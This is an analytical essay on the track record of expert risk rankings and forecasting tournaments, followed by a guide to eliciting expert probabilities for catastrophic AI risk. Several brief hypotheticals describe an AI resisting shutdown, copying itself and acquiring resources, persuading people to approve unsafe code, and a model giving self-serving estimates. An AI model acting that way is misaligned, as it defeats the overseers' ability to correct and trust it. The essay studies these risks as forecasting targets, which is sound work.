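An earlier study, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015), reached almost the opposite conclusion about the Forum's experts. It used news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to classify each of the 50 risks in the Forum's 2013 edition as active or inactive in each month from 2000 to 2012, giving 7,800 data points. It then converted the experts' average likelihood ratings into probabilities, with 1 on the five-point scale becoming 0%, 3 becoming 50% and 5 becoming 100%.

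Szymanski and colleagues found that the historical record was more than 20 million times as probable under a model using probabilities based on the experts' ratings as under one that treated all 50 risks as equally likely. They call the ratings a "nearly perfect forecast" of how often the risks occur.

The experts' ratings were not really a forecast, because the experts gave them in the last year of the 13-year record and had lived through the whole period. Rating some of the risks as likely took no foresight, because they were lasting conditions. Severe income disparity, for example, was active 90% of the time in the researchers' simulations. News coverage may also have improved the match between the ratings and the record, since a much-reported risk is easier for researchers to find and for experts to remember.

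The two studies are compatible because panels may be good at describing recent conditions and still be poor at anticipating how those conditions will change.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Three large shocks show how this worked in practice. For each, the table gives the relevant result from the last edition before the event.

| Event | Edition | What the panel thought |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | January 2008 | Asset price collapse 1st by both likelihood and impact |
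| Inflation surge, from spring 2021 | January 2021 | Price instability 3rd among threats expected in three to five years |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | January 2022 | Interstate conflict outside the top ten over ten years |

The World Economic Forum's risk rankings did best on the financial crisis. *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) lists the top five risks in every edition from 2007 to 2019. In January 2007, about half a year before defaults on risky American mortgages accelerated, the Forum ranked a collapse in asset prices 1st by impact and 5th by likelihood. It gave good reasons, noting that house prices in most mature markets had doubled in real terms in ten years and had never been so high relative to incomes.

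The warning in the Forum's January 2008 report was stronger, but it was less impressive because credit markets had been in trouble since August 2007 and economists later dated the start of the US recession to December 2007. According to *Global Risks 2008*, a blog post from later that year, the Forum put the probability of an asset price collapse above 20% and the likely loss above $1 trillion. PreventionWeb's summary of the report, *Global risks 2008*, adds that the Forum feared a US recession within 12 months.

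Even this success is hard to score because the Forum's highest band, "above 20%", covered everything up to certainty. A forecaster who meant 21% would have a Brier score of 0.62 for the crisis, much worse than a coin toss, while one who meant 95% would score almost zero.

The Forum's panels also kept asset price collapse 1st on both lists in 2009 and 2010. Share prices kept falling until March 2009, but no new collapse on the scale of 2008 followed in the ten years after either edition. A panel that repeats a warning every year will eventually give it in a year when the event happens. The World Economic Forum's 2026 edition ranks an asset bubble burst 18th in its two-year outlook, up seven places, but what markets do by 2028 won't show whether that rank was right.

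### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In the January 2021 edition, about 53% of respondents expected price instability to become a critical threat to the world in three to five years. Consumer prices in the United States rose by 4.7% on average in 2021, and annual inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The respondents identified the problem but expected it years later than it came.

Respondents may also have been thinking of falling prices, which the item covered along with rising ones, since they answered in 2020, when lockdowns had caused demand to collapse. The next edition's ranking was worse. American inflation was at 7% when that edition appeared in January 2022, but the panel did not rank price instability among its top ten risks for either the next two years or the next ten.

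The 2008 edition of the World Economic Forum's risk report linked the danger of inflation to high energy and food prices. A year later, the Forum wrote that deflation had replaced inflation as a key concern, but warned that government and central bank stimulus could cause inflation in the long run. Inflation stayed low in most rich countries for the next ten years and surged only after the even larger stimulus of the pandemic. The Forum may therefore have been right that stimulus could cause inflation but wrong about when.

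The cost-of-living crisis topped the two-year ranking in 2023, but in the 2025 edition inflation ranked 32nd of 33 risks over ten years. The low ranking may prove correct, but the panel's concern about inflation has mostly followed the inflation rate.

### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, six weeks after the Forum published that year's report. The respondents, surveyed the previous autumn, had not ranked interstate conflict among the ten most damaging risks for the coming decade, although they ranked geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions, 10th.

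An earlier panel had done much better. In the tables from Costola and colleagues, interstate conflict ranked 1st by likelihood and 4th by impact in the 2015 edition. Those ratings covered ten years, and the invasion fell well within that period. Interstate conflict was still 4th by likelihood in 2016, then dropped out of both top fives for the next three editions.

In its review of 20 years of reports, the World Economic Forum says that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and other recent wars have "validated" respondents' heightened long-term concern about conflict. This is fair to the 2015 panel, though its members answered after Russia had annexed Crimea and during the fighting in eastern Ukraine. But the 2022 panel rated the danger lower than the 2015 panel had, even though the invasion was closer, so the invasion must also count against the 2022 ranking.

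The respondents' failure to predict the date is understandable because, as the World Economic Forum observed in 2007, the conditions for a war may be easy to identify, but the exact sequence of events that starts it is impossible to predict. The respondents' low ranking of war for the whole decade is harder to excuse, since Russia had already taken Ukrainian territory by force and the conflict was unresolved.

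### "Does not offer predictions"

In 2009 the Forum wrote that risks it had identified in the previous two editions had "materialized with huge consequences". Because the Forum takes credit when its warnings prove right, its repeated statement that the report "does not offer predictions" is a less convincing reason to dismiss all these comparisons.

In *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), published by the World Economic Forum, Catherine Bolgar wrote that the Forum's global risks report was "never intended as a crystal ball", but also listed concerns that had come to pass. The list includes the financial crisis, the debt crises in Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and an oil price that rose from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008. Bolgar mentions one false alarm, the slowdown in China. Bolgar was writing for Zurich, which helped to produce the reports, and the article gives Bolgar's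 own views, not the Forum's.

Some of the other hits show why definitions matter. Floods and storms were among the most likely risks in the 2011 edition, and that year brought severe floods in Thailand and Australia. But as Bolgar acknowledges, floods and extreme weather strike somewhere in the world every year, so the forecast was almost certain to come true. Bolgar also connects the top risk by likelihood in 2007, a breakdown of critical information infrastructure, with the Stuxnet computer worm that became public in 2010. Stuxnet sabotaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site but didn't cause a general breakdown, so a judge using a definition written in 2007 might well have scored the forecast as a miss.

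In *Revisiting the forecasts made in the 2019 World Risk Poll report*, Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, reviews its own predictions, which most organisers do not do. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of people in Eastern Europe who felt less safe rose from 21% to 27%. This matched the charity's forecast, but the share also rose worldwide, so the result is weaker evidence of foresight than a rise only in Eastern Europe would have been.

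If the Forum's list is only a prompt for planners, the fairest test is whether it left out any major shock. The list included asset prices, pandemics, price instability and war between states before they became crises, so it passes easily. But a list of thirty or more broad risks will cover nearly everything, and planners with limited budgets still need to know which risks to address first.

### How forecasters did on AI progress

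Forecasting tournaments produce much better evidence than rankings do, because their organisers define the events and ask for probabilities. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on the questions that have resolved so far from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), but both badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI later achieved.

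| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If each row is treated as one yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

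The specialists were clearly less wrong. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities across the four rows gives a factor of about 65 in their favour. That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results are not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which largely explains all four.

The specialists' advantage on AI may also come partly from a general optimism about technology. On two questions about climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from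 specialists. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but a tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, or one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have missed the financial crisis and done badly on AI.

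Extending the trend worked well in another test. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models with those of people. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

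As forecast, AI models matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from datasets, where looking up past frequencies helps a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system has since overtaken superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

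AI has also solved mathematical problems far harder than those in school competitions. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems in the same field, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. These results don't affect any forecaster's Brier score, because the resolved XPT questions were about benchmarks and competitions. But a forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025 can hardly have expected that by the end of 2026 it would solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

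The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which specialists gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the specialists' forecast by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1.

### Does underestimating AI's abilities mean underestimating its dangers?

There is a good argument that errors in forecasting AI progress bear on forecasts of AI risk. Many people thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely because they expected slow progress, but progress was faster than they expected. When the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold.

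The LEAP panel's forecasts suggest how large the correction should be. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 0.17%. If they raise that chance to 60% because of the past year's events, their estimate of the risk should rise to 0.63%, nearly four times as high. The specialists should also correct their estimates, since they too gave AI's achievements a low probability.

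The argument against is that a forecast of risk depends not only on how capable AI becomes but also on whether people can control it, whether they give it access to weapons or infrastructure, and how well they defend themselves. An AI's proof in mathematics is weak evidence about any of these. More capable AI could even reduce some dangers, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. The XPT's more accurate forecasters also did not consistently take either side of the argument about risk.

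Forecasters might also point out that AI's abilities have far exceeded the expectations of 2022, yet by December 2026 AI hadn't caused a disaster with mass casualties. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected such a disaster by now, but few specialists did. In the XPT, the specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. Both are so low that if no catastrophe happens by 2030, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

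People who gave low estimates of catastrophe because they expected slow AI progress should therefore raise them, several-fold if that was their main reason. People who already assumed rapid progress and still considered catastrophe unlikely have less reason to change their minds. They disagree with the specialists about what highly capable AI would do, and no resolved forecasting question has tested that.

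Forecasts of smaller disasters could test views of AI risk sooner. The LEAP panel's median figures imply about a 16% chance that by 2031 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If a sceptic puts the chance at 2%, such an event is about eight times as likely under the panel's forecast as under the sceptic's. The absence of one is only about 1.2 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast, so one quiet period would prove little. A dozen forecasts like this, about different kinds of harm, would begin to show whose view of the danger is more accurate.

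## How to elicit judgements of catastrophic AI risk

Respondents to the GRPS score 33 risks in one sitting, so they can't think for long about any of them. Elicitation is a more thorough way to get people's judgements, usually as probabilities. Engineers rely on it when failures are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 safety assessment of five American nuclear plants.

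A study of catastrophic AI risk could use most of these methods, though some work less well for an event that has never happened. The work has eight steps, and each has critics.

### Define the event, threshold, date and policy scenario

Experts' probabilities are comparable only if the experts are estimating the same thing. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) advises organisers to specify the time, place and units in every question, and to have at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the draft for ambiguity.

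A small ambiguity in a question can distort the answers. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a study of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until they pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The study's designers wanted estimates of how AI would change the $550,000 figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one of the two models stayed within 6% of the human experts' median at every level of AI ability.

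Using several thresholds in one question causes problems. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues set separate thresholds for deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. They acknowledge that these may not be equally severe, since a lasting global dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to their threshold of one million deaths. Respondents may also have had different kinds of harm in mind. It is safer to use one threshold per question, with deaths in one question and financial losses in another.

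The definition also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that this is hard even for ordinary cyberattacks, because databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. An organiser could count an event only if it would not have reached the threshold without AI, and name the people who will judge this.

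A forecast of AI risk depends on whether it assumes that governments will act. The Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario assumed no new measures, but governments would probably respond to the first serious accident, so a probability for that scenario isn't a forecast of what will happen. Organisers should also ask for a probability without specifying a policy scenario.

The main objection to precise definitions is that they leave out harms that are hard to count, such as a gradual loss of human control in which nobody dies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a measurement that someone could make in principle. For loss of control, experts could estimate the chance that by 2036 an AI system will have kept running for six months while its developer tried to shut it down. That covers only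 part of the worry, but a few such questions would be more informative than one vague question about everything.

### Break the risk into parts

Few people have a ready answer to how likely AI is to cause a disaster, but a security specialist may have a good idea of how often criminals attack hospitals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore split each scenario into parameters that experts can estimate one at a time. For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

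yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of several steps, such as getting into a network and then avoiding detection.

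Murray and colleagues first set each parameter for a world without AI. Experts then estimate how it would change if criminals had an AI system at each of about five levels of ability, with each level described by the hardest test task the system can solve. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time, which gives a spread of possible totals.

Deciding how many questions to split a risk into takes some trial and error. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) studied how AI might persuade people to make decisions that weaken human control, such as approving unsafe code. The first version of the survey had a question for every variable in the study's model, and participants found it slow and hard to reason about in such detail. The second version asked for one overall judgement of each scenario, taking into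 account how often such decisions arise, how persuasive AI would be and how much harm would follow. This was too much for participants to weigh at once, and it was unclear which factor had driven their answers.

The final version had a separate question for each of these factors and one about how realistic the scenario was. Participants then ranked the scenarios. None of them complained that the questions were too fine or too coarse. This is evidence that people can answer such a survey, though not that their answers are accurate. The GRPS severity question is more like the version Levy and colleagues rejected, because respondents have to combine likelihood and harm in their heads.

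Separate questions also helped to show where participants disagreed. The final survey had eight usable responses. When asked about the unsafe code, one participant thought AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision by less than five percentage points, while several said more than 30. That participant assumed that monitoring software would catch the flaw anyway. Levy and colleagues concluded that surveys should state which safeguards are in place, or ask for estimates with and without them.

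Critics can fairly object that errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. Experts who overestimated every step by ten percentage points would get 7.8%, and those who underestimated by the same amount would get 1.0%. These figures also assume that the steps are independent. If a single AI ability determined whether all five succeeded, the chance would be 50%. Jackson and colleagues note that AI's abilities tend to improve together and that the number of possible links between parameters grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

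A list of scenarios will also be incomplete. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks alone, far too many to model. Adding up the probabilities of the few that an organiser does model therefore gives a figure closer to a minimum than a total. But people also tend to judge an event more likely when its parts are named. A sensible check is to ask experts for the overall probability as well and have them explain any mismatch.

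### Recruit several panels and report each one separately

Two panels of human cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect criminals' chances of developing malicious software. Their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz. If the organisers had recruited only one panel, readers could not have known how much the result depended on its members.

For AI risk, the panels could include AI specialists, superforecasters, and experts on the particular danger, such as virologists or network engineers. Levy and colleagues also want AI companies to run the exercise internally, because the companies know their own safeguards best. But Jackson and colleagues warn that companies also have commercial reasons to make their systems look safe. Reporting company staff's judgements as a separate panel would let readers use their knowledge without mixing it into the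 other panels' results.

Hemming and colleagues recommend limiting each panel to 10 to 20 people, because accuracy improves little beyond six to twelve. They suggest recruiting people with varied backgrounds who can understand the questions, since age, publications and reputation poorly predict who will judge well.

Pooling the panels would make the result depend on how many people were recruited from each group. Suppose specialists give a catastrophe a 20% chance on average and forecasters give it 1%. A pooled panel of 80 specialists and 20 forecasters would average 16.2%, while a panel of 20 specialists and 80 forecasters would average 4.8%.

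Organisers should also publish how many people they invited, how they found them and how many finished, because self-selection could heavily skew the results when the response rate is as low as the Delphi study's. They could ask those who decline for just their overall probability and compare the answers with the panel's.

Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to a long list of experts in the hope that enough will reply. They distinguish surveys from structured expert judgement. A large survey can show how common an opinion is within a profession, which a panel of 15 can't. But a widespread opinion may be one that few people have examined closely.

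### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The IDEA protocol is named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first investigate the questions and make private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates under codenames and discuss the reasons for the differences with a facilitator's help. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these using a mathematical rule. The protocol grew out of the Australian government's need for better judgements about pests and diseases, and researchers later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies.

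To estimate the probability of an event, experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then their best guess. This order encourages them to consider both extremes before settling on a number. For a quantity, such as the number of deaths, they also state how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The organiser then rescales the ranges to a common confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 20, a lower limit of 10 and 60% confidence in the range, the lower limit at 80% confidence becomes 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60, or about 6.7.

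Hemming and colleagues describe an exercise in which experts estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or lower, but the remaining guess was high enough to raise the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The example slightly overstates the protocol's benefit, because using the median would have kept the high guess from distorting the result without any discussion. But the discussion gave the group a chance to find out whether the expert who gave it had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't.

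The protocol's second round is private to discourage people from conforming after the discussion, and the facilitator doesn't seek consensus. In debates about AI, people seem more likely to hold on to their views than to conform, since months of argument in the XPT hardly moved either side. Discussion is unlikely to resolve disagreements about AI in the distant future, but it could remove disagreements like the one about monitoring software, where participants had answered different questions without realising it. Publishing the estimates from both rounds would show readers how much the discussion changed them.

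### Weight experts by their performance

An organiser may want to give more weight to people who have shown good judgement. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by asking experts test questions from their own field to which the organiser knows, or will soon learn, the answers. For each question, experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The 5th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

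Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. With 20 test questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5th percentile about once, between the 5th percentile and the median nine times, between the median and the 95th percentile nine times, and above the 95th percentile once. The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from this pattern. It is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains: the chance that an expert whose probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly through bad luck. If s is the share of answers in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share, the score for N questions is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds:

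2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

| Where 20 true answers fall | Outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.0001 |

Experts could protect their calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The model combines the two scores into an overall score that determines each expert's weight, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke's version multiplies them. Because calibration scores fall so steeply, a confident expert who is often wrong ends up with almost no weight.

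Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so it would be hard to attribute their errors to bad luck. To test performance weights, the team calculated them from 80% of each study's questions and checked them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that combines accuracy and information. The team also shuffled answers at random among each panel's members, and concluded that luck could explain the differences between experts in perhaps a fifth of the panels.

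Performance weighting helps less when only a best guess is needed. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted combination did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions, and weighting reduced errors by a further factor of only about 1.13.

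The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. The researchers set the weights using different combinations of 13 questions, and eight experts received some weight under at least one combination. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the questions used.

Good questions for testing forecasters of catastrophic AI risk are hard to find. An organiser could ask how a forthcoming model will score on a hacking test, how many incidents of a certain kind companies will report next quarter, or how much AI helped novices in a trial whose results are not yet public. These questions would test knowledge of AI's abilities and of small harms, but someone who predicts both well may still have no special insight into catastrophes. In the XPT, short-run accuracy didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk,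 so giving more weight to accurate forecasters might not have changed the overall estimate.

Test questions are still worthwhile because they expose overconfidence. But until someone shows that these questions also identify people who judge catastrophic risk well, organisers should publish the weighted result beside the unweighted one.

### Combine the answers and publish them all

If five experts give an AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 12.6% and the median is 2%. A third way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.030, which corresponds to a probability of 2.9%.

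| Five experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| The lowest becomes 0.0001% | 12.6% | 2% | 0.7% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |

The mean is appropriate if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, and here it gives a 12.6% chance of catastrophe. But the expert who said 50% accounts for nearly four-fifths of that figure, and the mean would be almost the same whether the most sceptical expert said one in a thousand or one in a million.

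An organiser who uses the median relies on the middle estimate and ignores how far the others are from it. This protects the result against typing errors and deliberate exaggeration, but it would also hide a well-founded warning from two experts on a panel of five.

The geometric mean of odds works well when experts' errors are multiplicative, so that odds ten times too low are as likely as odds ten times too high. If new evidence triples every expert's odds, it also triples the combined odds, which isn't generally true when averaging probabilities. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to the exact size of tiny probabilities, which experts can hardly judge, and a single answer of zero makes the combined result zero.

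On ordinary questions, organisers can find the best rule for combining forecasts by comparing the results with what happened. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues did this for geopolitical forecasts and found that averaging the forecasts' log odds, then moving the result closer to 0% or 100%, beat simple averages. Nobody can repeat that test for AI catastrophes, so an organiser should choose a rule before seeing the answers and explain the choice.

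Combining experts' ranges needs even more care. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call this mistake common and severe. They prefer to average the probabilities that experts give to each possible value. In this example, that would produce a wide range with most of the probability near its two ends. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Hemming and colleagues still recommend averaging the limits because it is simple, though they acknowledge that large reviews have found it performs poorly.

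Panels need to publish the individual answers, whichever rule they use to combine them. A reader who sees only 2.9% can't tell whether five people roughly agreed or whether their answers ranged from 0.1% to 50%. A government can plan around the estimate if the experts agreed, but if they didn't, it might do better to find out why one expert considers the catastrophe 500 times as likely as another does. Organisers can use codenames to publish every answer and its reasons without embarrassing anyone, though in a small field they may have to leave out identifying details.

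### Reward honesty when the outcome comes late or never

Experts may exaggerate a danger to attract attention to it, play it down to seem sensible, or answer carelessly. Forecasting tournaments discourage this by rewarding accuracy, but measures such as the Brier score require a known outcome. Few people would think harder about 2100 for a prize that would probably be paid after their death, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

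In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring. Forecasters work in separate groups, each tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer. In an experiment with questions whose answers later became known, forecasters who competed this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome.

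Reciprocal scoring can reward people for predicting a shared mistake. Someone with good private evidence that AI is much more dangerous than others think would score better by leaving it out of their answer, because the other group doesn't have it. In the XPT, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so they would have done badly under reciprocal scoring whether or not they were right about AI.

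Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to protect minority opinions. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose respondents predict that 20% of the panel will give AI catastrophe a probability above 10%, but 30% do. Each respondent in that 30% scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and everyone else scores ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. A second score rewards respondents for predicting the shares accurately. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. They therefore expect their opinion to be more common than the rest of the panel will predict, so they should expect their sincere answer to score best.

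Prelec's proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Disagreements about AI seem to come largely from different starting assumptions, so the proof supports using the method less well here than in many other fields. The method is also hard to explain, and respondents who don't understand it have to trust the organiser that honest answers score best. Even if it works perfectly, it rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong.

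Neither method is reliable enough for deciding whose answers count. But asking each panel to predict the others' answers takes little effort, and would show whether specialists and forecasters understand each other's views. It would be better to base payments on scores from questions that resolve soon.

### Add near-term indicators and conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 an independent evaluator will find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the evaluator does find this, the expert would put the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at 15%, and otherwise at 2%. The overall probability should then be:

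0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2% = 4.6%

If the same expert gave an overall probability of 10%, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the expert can correct it straight away. At the end of 2028, everyone will know which of the two conditional figures applies. An expert who then wants to keep the old estimate has to explain what has changed.

Murray and colleagues make every estimate conditional on how difficult a task AI can do. When a new model solves a harder task, the organiser can look up the experts' estimate for that difficulty. This stops working once models solve every task in the test, so organisers have to replace tests as AI improves. Murray and colleagues also hope to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. Such trials could check individual parameters long before anyone could check the probability of a catastrophe.

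Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted estimates to be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. Examples of such evidence include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of an assumption behind the estimates. A yearly survey such as the GRPS can miss all of these.

Indicators may resolve less disagreement than organisers hope. Even one of the best questions from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was expected to close little of the gap between the two sides. People can also misread conditional answers as claims about cause and effect. An expert might think a catastrophe more likely in a world with a strict AI treaty because governments would probably sign one only after a frightening accident. To find out whether the treaty would help, organisers have to ask what would happen if governments signed it in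 otherwise identical circumstances.

### Language models as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues estimate that experts need up to a month of part-time work for a single cyberattack scenario, and few people know enough about both AI and the danger in question. Several teams have therefore tried replacing the experts with language models. The organiser gives a model several expert roles, such as malware analyst or intelligence officer, and puts its answers through the same rounds as a human panel's.

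Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts by hiding one AI system's score on a set of hacking tasks and asking them to predict it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. In the malicious software study, GPT-5.1 came within five points of one of the human panels, much closer than the two panels were to each other.

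A simulated panel is also easy to question again. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise with observations from after 2018 added to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the original 22 experts for this would have been expensive.

However, the simulated experts vary less than they appear to. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points at first, and by 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's answers. The same role played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so an organiser who wants independent opinions needs several models. The stated ranges were also too narrow to rely on, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

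Newer models are much better forecasters, but predicting one score from a list of similar ones is far easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. In the sea-level study, the two models' medians for 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular. A model may repeat opinions from its training data, and a more capable one might give answers that serve its own ends.

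For now, language models seem most useful for testing draft questions, because they can reveal ambiguous wording in an afternoon. An organiser who also wants the models' estimates should report them as a separate panel and name the models.

### Do numbers give a false sense of precision?

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that a detailed model can look accurate when its results depend on guesses. Their concern was milder than the view, held by some people, that nobody should put a number on an unprecedented event. Where data are poor, they suggested combining several weak sources of evidence to get an estimate of at least the right order of magnitude.

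The criticism is right about results like 12.6%, whose last digit is meaningless. But replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the uncertainty. One expert may call a risk "significant" and another "remote" when both mean 2%, and no later event could prove either of them wrong. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold can be proved wrong, while a forecast of a significant increase can't. Surveys that avoid probabilities still use numbers. AI's ten-year severity score of 5.28 has two decimal places, but nobody can say how much harm it represents.

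Rough numbers can also be enough for a decision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of an event that kills a million people. The measure would save 500 lives on average at the lowest of the five experts' estimates (0.1%) and 250,000 at the highest (50%). If saving 500 lives is worth the cost, the government can adopt the measure without deciding which expert is right. If the measure must save 100,000 lives to be worth the cost, the decision depends on which expert is right, and the government has a reason to pay for more research.

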